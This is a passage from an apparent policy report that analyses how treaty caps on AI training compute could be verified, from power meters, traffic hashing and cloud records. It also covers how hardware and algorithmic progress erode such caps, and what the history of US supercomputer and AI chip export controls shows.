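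Time also limits hidden work, which has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. More declared work increases the uncertainty about energy but leaves less free time, so β is highest at an intermediate level of declared work. For the A100, this worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, which is within the usual range for large training runs.

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

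| What the inspector has or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| A power meter, and confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-runs of the declared work at a known clock speed and pattern of memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work is at least as energy-hungry as the language-model computations in the tests | 0.071 |
| The chip is warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

The worst-case value of 1.16 is an upper bound that assumes every factor favours the cheat. Kimpson and colleagues showed that β is at least 0.41 by comparing pairs of runs, one honest and one cheating, that used the same total energy. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, which they consider highly likely for frontier training, the upper bound falls to 0.66, or to 0.23 with re-running.

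Inspectors cannot achieve the lower values in the table today. No deployable method lets them independently read a chip's clock speed, and without that reading β stays at about 1 even if they re-run the declared work. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheater would do. Quoting 0.059 as the accuracy of a power meter would be a mistake.

Whether a power meter can verify a cap depends on the site's size relative to the limit. A thousand A100s can perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If the results for a single chip also held for the whole site, a β of 1.16 would correspond to 2.8 × 10^24 hidden operations and a β of 0.41 to about 10^24. A power meter therefore could not confirm that the site had kept to MIRI's limit of 10^24. Under the strictest conditions, the hidden work could be at most 1.4 × 10^23, which would be low enough to verify the limit. But the amount of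 work that could be hidden grows with the site, and at about 7,000 A100s it would again reach 10^24 within 90 days, even under those conditions.

A looser limit is easier to check. Even with a β of 1.16, hiding 10^27 operations in 90 days would take about 355,000 A100s. At that limit, power-meter readings could be useful evidence at all but the largest sites, provided that inspectors add up the work that could be hidden over longer periods and across sites.

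These calculations go beyond what the study measured. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s and left open how to extend β to a facility where many chips share power and cooling. They read energy use from the chip's own counter, and expect an external meter to be less precise. They also could not control the clock speed, so the true worst case may be above 1.16. But a cheat may be unable to combine all the favourable conditions that the upper bound assumes, which would make β lower.

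If an owner has agreed to switch off some chips under a hardware cap, the inspector only has to confirm with a power meter that those chips draw no power.

### Recording network traffic

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device on the connections between a data centre and the outside world computes a hash of all data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data change and which nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data.

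Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes and re-runs the computation that supposedly produced them. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

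The design does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.

So far the device exists only as a specification and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues point out that similar equipment already works at full speed in other settings, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

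The device would make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of a data centre, but it would not prevent the work or count the operations, so an operations cap would still need a separate check on what the chips did. The design assumes that inspectors have closed off every other way for data to leave the building. Even then, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could send out up to 40 megabits per second in hidden messages, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would remove most of this hidden capacity, which is another reason DeepSeek's software matters.

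Baker and colleagues also consider recording the traffic between chips inside a data centre, which would reveal much more about the computation. Researchers have not yet worked out how to analyse these recordings to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work.

### What an inspector would learn

Checking a training run by repeating part of it requires the data, the code, the settings and an intermediate copy of the model. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, and a rival who obtained them could catch up without doing the research. For a military laboratory, the training data could also reveal what a system is for. Less intrusive checks carry risks too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location and capacity of a data centre can expose other strategic information.

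One remedy is to do the sensitive work where neither side can take away anything but the result of the check. Shavit proposed a computing cluster that both sides trust, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Hashes let the inspecting side confirm that the data the developer brings in are the same data it committed to earlier.

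Confidential computing aims to do the same inside an ordinary data centre. The two sides agree on a program, each supplies its own secret input, and the hardware shows them only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this is secure against every state. Ansari reports that current versions for AI chips do not cover work spread across many chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

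Power meters and other equipment outside the chips reveal much less, and for the same reason they prove much less. The results for β show that this trade-off can be steep, because the largest improvements came from re-running the declared work and making assumptions about the hidden work.

Baker and colleagues would also limit the checks to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips over multiple months. This would spare small firms and most university laboratories. But 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore require inspectors to examine projects smaller than this, which would put the secrets of many more organisations at risk.

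Some verification hardware could also switch chips off remotely. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, because it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Domestic regulators and rival states

A domestic regulator can check compliance without special chips, starting with records that companies already keep. For billing, cloud companies record the number and type of chips each customer uses, how long they are used, and how they are connected. The regulator can order cloud companies to hand over these records, use them to estimate a developer's compute, and compare the estimate with the total the developer reported. It can also require developers to keep training logs and prosecute anyone who falsifies them. Engineers can testify about what they worked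 on.

Cloud companies can also use software to recognise AI training from measurements such as power and network use. Ansari cites a system that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only with cooperative users. Kimpson and colleagues mention later work in which disguising the workload made such systems less accurate.

Domestic checks have gaps as well. A developer with its own data centre does not appear in any cloud company's records, and a single cloud company has records of only its own share of a run that uses several. A regulator can close both gaps by inspecting private sites and requiring cloud companies to pool their records. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have so far relied on the figures developers report, without an independent technical way to check them.

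Rival states cannot subpoena each other's records. A government that signed the treaty might be running the forbidden training itself, and it could falsify the documents and order its engineers to keep quiet. Shavit assumes an opponent who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A check against such an opponent must make discovery likely enough to deter a violation, but it does not have to be perfect.

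States have accepted intrusive checks when they got the same in return. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles so it could be certain the United States was keeping to the same limits. Baker and colleagues also describe a partial substitute for a subpoena, borrowed from nuclear agreements. A treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors do not have to prove what the other side was hiding.

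Trust in the equipment is a harder problem. If one state's companies design a chip with an operation counter, a rival will suspect that it contains a back door. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of examining a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable state, so their own design does without a shared processor. Ansari argues that verification hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, but it might compromise a whole production run at the factory.

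Because any one method might fail, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, recording of network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually become confident in the combination. The last three layers rely on people and need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until much more research is done.

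On the timetable Ansari cites, rival states that agreed on an operations cap at the end of 2026 would not have enough chips with secure counters until 2032 at the earliest. In the meantime, they could inspect declared sites, search for large hidden ones, and switch off any chips whose use they could not verify.

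## What faster and more efficient chips do to each limit

If secure counters don't reach enough chips until 2032, the chips on sale by then will probably be more than four times as fast as today's. Each improvement in hardware may increase the computation allowed under a limit on hardware. It also makes a limit on operations easier to break in secret, though the amount of computation that limit allows stays the same.

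In the formula C = N × P × U × T, a cap on the number of chips fixes N but not P, the speed of each chip, so faster chips allow more computation. A cap on power or spending fixes neither, and it allows more combined speed as chips perform more operations per joule or per dollar. A speed cap fixes N × P and an operations cap fixes C, so better chips do not change what either allows. A memory cap fixes the size of model that a site can hold, but faster chips let the site train that model on more data in the same time.

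### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the speed of a single chip in 16-bit arithmetic had grown by 36% a year. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which came out in August 2025, is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, which came out almost three years earlier. That is close to what the trend predicts.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. This matches the figure in its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which appeared before the newest chips were on sale.

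Performance per dollar has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, though the 90% confidence interval is wide, at 36% to 66%. Rahman used an older estimate of 37%. At 49% a year, a fixed budget buys more than seven times as much chip speed after five years.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose a drafter thinks a run of 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous and no developer will train a model for longer than a year. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in a year. A cap of 8,000 chips therefore leaves a tenfold safety margin if the chips are H100s.

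If chips become faster by a factor g each year, the computation that the cap allows after t years is g^t times what it was at the start. The margin m runs out when g^t = m, which gives:

t = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

With growth of 1.3 times a year, a margin of 10 lasts ln(10) ÷ ln(1.3) = 2.303 ÷ 0.262, or about 8.8 years. At the measured rate of 1.36, it lasts 7.5 years. The same formula works for power and spending.

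| Limit | What improves | Yearly growth | Margin of 2 | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | speed per chip | 1.36 | 2.3 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Power | operations per joule | 1.40 | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 14 years |
| Spending | operations per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 12 years |
| Speed or operations | nothing that changes the limit | 1.00 | no expiry | no expiry | no expiry |
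| No limit | frontier training compute | 5 | 5 months | 17 months | 2.9 years |

These periods assume that utilisation and the length of the longest training run stay the same. Better algorithms shorten all of them, even the indefinite ones, because they reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model.

The bottom row is the best argument for limiting inputs. Epoch AI finds that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth therefore came from developers spending more, and a cap on chips, power or spending stops that part. Hardware would still improve, but that alone takes about six or seven years to raise training compute as much as the industry as a whole does in 17 months.

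Whether a cap limits chips, power or spending changes how long it lasts by less than two years at a margin of 10. The size of the margin matters more. Each doubling of the margin adds 2.3 years under a chip cap, but also halves the computation available to developers.

How long a cap lasts also depends on the newest chip on sale. The H100 dates from 2022, and 8,000 of the newer Blackwell Ultra chips can already perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The cap in the example is about four times that, a margin that lasts four and a half years. A drafter who uses the H100, the common yardstick, will overestimate how long the cap lasts.

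### Why the averages can mislead

Chip performance per dollar improves unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who set a spending cap in mid-2024 based on the previous 18 months of data would have expected a tenfold margin to last 40 years. At the rate of the next 18 months, it would last just over three years.

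Performance per dollar also varies widely between buyers. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, and a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much. Part of Google's advantage comes from the accounting, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas other companies also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A spending cap that counted costs the same way would allow Google several times as much computation as a competitor with the same budget.

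Inflation slightly slows this loosening. A dollar cap that isn't adjusted for inflation loosens by 45% a year instead of 49%, so a tenfold margin lasts about five months longer.

A power cap on a whole site also covers cooling and the parts of servers other than the chips, so making these more efficient leaves more power for the chips. *AI energy use* lists an estimate that the chips account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. On that estimate, better servers and cooling could increase the allowed computation by a factor of at most 2.5 in total.

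The cap itself can change the rate of improvement. Rahman assumes that chips would improve by 6% a year under a strict treaty, and at that rate a tenfold margin lasts about 40 years. But a limit on the number of chips would give manufacturers a reason to put more silicon into each one. They have some room to do so, since Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 already costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. A rule that counts chips therefore has to define a chip in a way that stops companies from avoiding the limit by selling bigger ones.

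### Shorter numbers

The 36% annual growth in speed per chip is for a fixed 16-bit number format, so it leaves out the large gains from using fewer bits for each number. According to a National Academies publication, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, thinks the gains in AI chips over the past decade came from this reduction, from 32 bits to 4, and not from smaller transistors.

Epoch AI's data suggest that both kinds of progress matter. The GB300 generation is about 120 times as fast as the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic and has about 200 times its total processing performance. The difference presumably comes from the newer chip's extra speed with very short numbers.

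Switching to a shorter number format can use up years of margin at once. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the switch reduces a tenfold margin under a chip cap to fivefold, which lasts 5.2 years instead of 7.5. Power and spending caps also loosen, because the same chips do more operations for the same electricity and price. Gains from shorter formats will eventually end, since no number can be shorter than one bit.

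The effect on a speed cap depends on the unit. If the cap is in plain FLOP/s, a developer could break it by changing the number format on hardware that previously complied. If the cap is on 16-bit speed, the same change can double the operations per second without breaking it. Setting the cap in total processing performance largely avoids both problems.

The same unit would work badly for an operations cap. If a treaty weighted each operation by its bit length, instead of counting every operation as one, a developer who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could do four times as many operations under the same cap. Operations on 4-bit numbers may be much less useful for training, but a weighted count would give developers an incentive to test whether they are.

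### Breaking a fixed limit with less hardware

As chips improve, a cap on speed or operations stays just as strict, but breaking it takes less equipment. The table starts with the H100 at its 2025 price and applies the measured rates of chip improvement to a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That run size is the threshold in the loosest proposed ban.

| Needed for 10^27 FLOP in a year | H100 | Chips 5 years further on | Chips 10 years further on |
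|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 80,000 | 17,000 | 3,700 |
| Power for the site | 110 MW | 20 MW | 4 MW |
| Price of the chips | $2.1 billion | $280 million | $39 million |

Power matters most for a search by satellite, which becomes unreliable for sites below about 10 MW. By around 2030, about seven years after the H100, a site of that size could break the loosest ban within a year.

Ordinary sites are also growing. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could perform 10^27 operations in about 20 days. The combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter increases 2.5-fold a year, so the share of sales that a violator would have to divert falls tenfold in two and a half years. If a registry loses track of a constant 1% of new chips, the missing computation also grows 2.5-fold a year.

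A fixed speed limit has the opposite problem for lawful owners, because it gradually covers more ordinary equipment. If speed per chip stays on trend, a single AI chip will be as fast as 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's definition of a cluster, in about 2031. If graphics cards for gamers improve at the same rate, one of them would pass that limit in about 2035. Epoch AI's data show that the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a slightly higher peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic than the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020.

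A cap on the speed of running models also allows more useful work over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Aguirre's limit on running speed would stay the same, but an AI system just below it could get more done.

Better chips help a violator only if the violator can get them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which governments track chip production closely enough that only monitored data centres receive new chips. Hidden sites would then have to rely on old hardware, so the first column of the table would still apply to them. Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers tracking production much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

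He also describes how it could fail. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips, refuse to open military data centres, or stay outside the agreement. Smuggled chips may leave no records for investigators to follow. He thinks that once AI hardware has spread widely, this might be effectively impossible to reverse. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

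### The record of supercomputer exports

The United States has already tried to regulate computer exports with a fixed speed threshold while chips improved. From the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, because the government wanted to keep powerful machines out of foreign weapons programmes. The threshold did not ban sales, but it had to separate dangerous computers from ordinary ones, as a cap would.

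In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Register (2001) reported that the Clinton administration raised the licensing threshold from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in its last year. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), describes the next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS.

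| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| before February 1994 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, including some that the table leaves out. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, or about 2.4-fold a year. A drafter in 1994 who expected the 36% annual growth that Epoch AI finds for AI chips would have predicted that this increase would take 22 years, but it took eight.

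Faster chips explain only part of the difference, because N in the formula rose along with P. The limit applied to whole computers, and manufacturers were putting more processors into each one. The government justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by pointing to servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. Buyers could also link cheap machines into clusters.

The government had wanted each policy to remain effective for 18 to 24 months, according to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of an official report on export controls. In the 17 months from August 2000 to January 2002, it announced two increases that raised the limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the government had kept the 1996 limit, it would have been treating nearly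 every new office computer as a strategic machine by then.

### What the auditors criticised

GAO mainly criticized the government for never showing how the higher limits would affect national security. The law required each justification to cover the availability of similar computers abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses. The Commerce Department concentrated on availability, holding that controls work only if the limit is above the speed of computers buyers can get elsewhere.

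Even the evidence on availability was weak. In December 2001 the President predicted in a report to Congress that ten companies would be widely selling computers of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten in 2002 and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Officials had relied on industry representatives, who told them that the machines would be sold in large numbers and that foreign competitors would win the market if the limit stayed the same. Commerce disagreed with GAO and said it had reviewed the matter thoroughly.

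The departments also disagreed about clusters. The State Department thought that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively, because countries could link slower ones together. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine. An earlier GAO report, *Export Controls* (2001), had criticised the administration for recognising that clusters were spreading without assessing what this would mean for security.

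A training cap would face similar pressure. If the limit exists because a certain amount of computation is dangerous, the danger does not fall when more companies sell that amount. But the limit becomes more expensive to enforce, and more lawful businesses want it changed. The American government responded to the costs, which were easier to see than the danger.

The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 without the consent of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. The State Department warned that this could make agreement on other matters harder. The group then adopted the American limit, replacing its own limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the change in American rules.

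### Replacing the unit

By 2002, officials and companies were telling GAO that MTOPS was outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become fast at for sound and video. This overstated these processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers and which the government considered more important for national security.

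Officials had considered counting processors, or adding memory and connection speed to the formula. They rejected these ideas because of problems with definitions, or because manufacturers would have had to reveal more secrets. Anyone drafting a hardware cap today faces the same objections to the same options.

The new unit, the weighted teraflop (WT), counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. The formula multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

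GAO also criticized the new limit of 0.75. Its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they chose it. They had relied partly on a public list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, which uses figures reported by the machines' owners. Since 2002, Commerce had approved 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them could be exported without a licence or conditions.

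The Defense Department replied that a list of every military use was impractical, and that computers become obsolete in three to six years anyway. GAO answered that computers no longer useful to the American government could still be useful to another country's military. Likewise, old AI chips can still add operations to a forbidden training run after their owners have replaced them.

Changing units also exposed forgotten figures. One part of the regulations still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor. Officials converted it to 0.00001 WT. Another provision referred to computers of up to 500 MTOPS, and the bureau admitted it had repeatedly overlooked this figure when it raised the main limit.

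The 2006 unit is still in use. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit again in 2009 and 2015, and AMD (2026) publishes scores in weighted teraflops for its server processors. The unit excludes short numbers, which made it more accurate in 2006. But AI training now depends on short numbers, so the government needed a different measure that includes them for AI chips.

### The record of AI chip exports

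In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips with both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 and the H100 met both thresholds.

Nvidia soon sold two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, with connections of 400 gigabytes per second. Epoch AI's data list them at the same 16-bit speeds as the A100 and the H100. Slower connections affect only utilisation, U in the formula. If they reduced it from 40% to 30%, a developer could still finish the same training run by taking a third longer or using a third more chips.

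A year later, the Commerce Department dropped the condition on connections. It kept the limit of 4,800 and added limits on performance per unit of chip area, to catch smaller chips that companies could combine. The A800 scores about 4,990 and the H800 about 15,840, so both now needed a licence. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia makes for gamers, scores about 5,300 and needed one too.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which runs at about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and scores roughly 2,400. The rule slowed developers in China but did not cap their total compute, because it limited the speed of each chip but not the number of chips. Buyers needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100, and Epoch AI's figures imply that they paid about three times as much for the same speed.

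Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s from the start of 2024 to the autumn of 2025. Those chips have the combined computing power of roughly 220,000 H100s. In a single cluster at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in four and a half months.

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed licences for the H20 too, which ended most of this trade faster than any change of metric had. Quarterly spending on the chip fell from $4.4 billion at the start of the year to $0.2 billion in the third quarter, although the government had by then said that it would grant licences.

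In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy, agreeing to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. These include the H200, which has the same speed as the H100 and more memory. The new figure is more than four times the 2022 limit, but only about half the score of a Blackwell Ultra in 16-bit arithmetic. As with supercomputers, the government became willing to license chips at a level of performance that had once been the frontier.

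Throughout this period the controls also depended on knowing where chips went after they were sold. Ansari points out that the controls assume the government can detect diversion through third countries and stop buyers from combining weaker chips or renting computation abroad, but provide no means of doing so. In September 2026 Epoch AI published evidence from trade records: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

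The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. That sum would buy about 64,000 H100s at the price Rahman uses, which includes the server and networking. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, so the true number would be lower. Even half as many could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

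## What better algorithms and more computation after training do to each limit

Faster chips don't loosen a cap on operations, but better algorithms do. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An operations cap at GPT-3's level would have allowed both models. A cap on chips, power or spending could not have separated them either, because no such cap restricts how much ability a developer gets from each operation.

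A capability cap between the two scores would have allowed GPT-3 and stopped gpt-oss-20b. Such a cap stays at the same level as methods improve, but it becomes harder to enforce because smaller and smaller training runs can produce a forbidden model. A regulator who uses training compute to choose which models to test therefore has to keep lowering the compute threshold.

### How fast methods improve

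The usual estimate is that a given level of ability takes about a third as much compute each year as the year before. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for the loss:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, not chips, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and estimated the growth rates from their data. In this formula, a model from 2023 behaves like a larger model from 2012 trained on more data.

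A later study by Ho and colleagues (2025), which includes some gains from post-training, gives sixfold a year as its main result. Two other methods in the study give tenfold and twentyfold.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher. He used an index that averages ten tests and tracked how the least training compute needed to reach each of several scores fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold a year at the median score level, and about 60-fold a year in an average that uses his own weights. The rates for individual levels range from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher expected a rate of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

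Ho gives an example of how such trend lines go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or roughly 240 million, over a year. The fivefold gap probably reflects differences between the two companies more than a month of research.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the large recent gains from reasoning. Scher includes post-training and measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability with less compute once someone has shown it is possible. They can distil the first model, train on its output or copy its methods, so catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier.

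The data are also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and developers can tune models to the tests. The 2024 study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho guesses that the rate across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6-fold for a fixed model size and amount of data.

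The formula for how long a margin lasts works for algorithms too. Under a chip cap, the yearly gain from algorithms multiplies the 1.36-fold gain from faster chips.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers | Margin of 10, operations cap | Margin of 10, chip cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 1 | for comparison | no expiry | 7.5 years |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | fixed data and model size | 4.9 years | 3 years |
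| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | mostly pre-training | 15 months | 13 months |
| Scher, median | 16 | catching up, 2023–2025 | 10 months | 9 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | catching up, 2023–2025 | 7 months | 6 months |

An operations cap lasts much longer than a chip cap if there is no algorithmic progress, but less than six months longer if progress is threefold or more.

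If the cap stops everyone from training a dangerous model, there is none to distil, so the rate at the frontier is the better guide for drafters. If a developer trained one before the cap took effect, the catch-up rate applies to everyone who can obtain its outputs.

Even Scher's critic expected the compute needed to match an existing model to fall quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times MIRI's proposed limit. The critic forecast that a year later about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the limit, would be enough for a similar score.

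### Smaller runs have gained less

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that better algorithms do not help small and large training runs equally, although a single yearly rate assumes that they do. The threefold estimate amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period, they could account for less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold.

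They then compared two designs at several sizes: the Transformer, on which today's language models run, and the LSTM, which it replaced. To reach one level of loss, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

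- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers;
- 3.7-fold from dividing compute better between model size and data;
- 2.6-fold from improvements that help equally at every scale.

At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over about a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues expect from better hardware over ten years.

This helps a cap less than it might seem to, because these small runs are far below every proposed limit. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed bans, is 100 million times larger than a run of 10^16 FLOP and about 77 times larger than the run to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Developers under any of the proposed bans would therefore keep the full benefit of the Transformer, and the ban would only stop that benefit from growing further with scale.

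How much that matters depends on future algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models. In the conventional one, ability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, so ability keeps rising under a fixed cap as long as the algorithms improve. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so progress would stop under a cap.

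The evidence against the conventional model does not seem conclusive, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as such. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated over several powers of ten. They did not experiment with better training data or study reinforcement learning. Ho suspects that better data explain much of the recent progress, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A cap on compute would do little to stop developers from improving their data.

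### Whether a cap slows the research

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigates how large this slowdown might be. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. He used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

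| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | basic design of the model | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | keeps values inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | compares tokens with less use of memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | divides a model's working values among many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

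Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under a cap. His operations cap is stricter in form than the treaty proposals, because it limits the total computation a researcher or company does in a given period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, while the treaty proposals limit each training run. His hardware cap limits the combined speed of the AI chips that one researcher or company may own and use.

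An operations cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s, one standard server. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The bans that governments might consider are far looser than either of these caps. MIRI, for instance, would let an owner keep 16 H100s without registering them.

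Caps on operations and caps on hardware stop different kinds of research. Developing ZeRO took very few operations, because showing that the method worked did not require training a whole model. But it did require chips with the combined speed of about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight H100s would have stopped the work, while an operations cap could not have. A quarter of the innovations in the catalogue used negligible operations, and many of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently.

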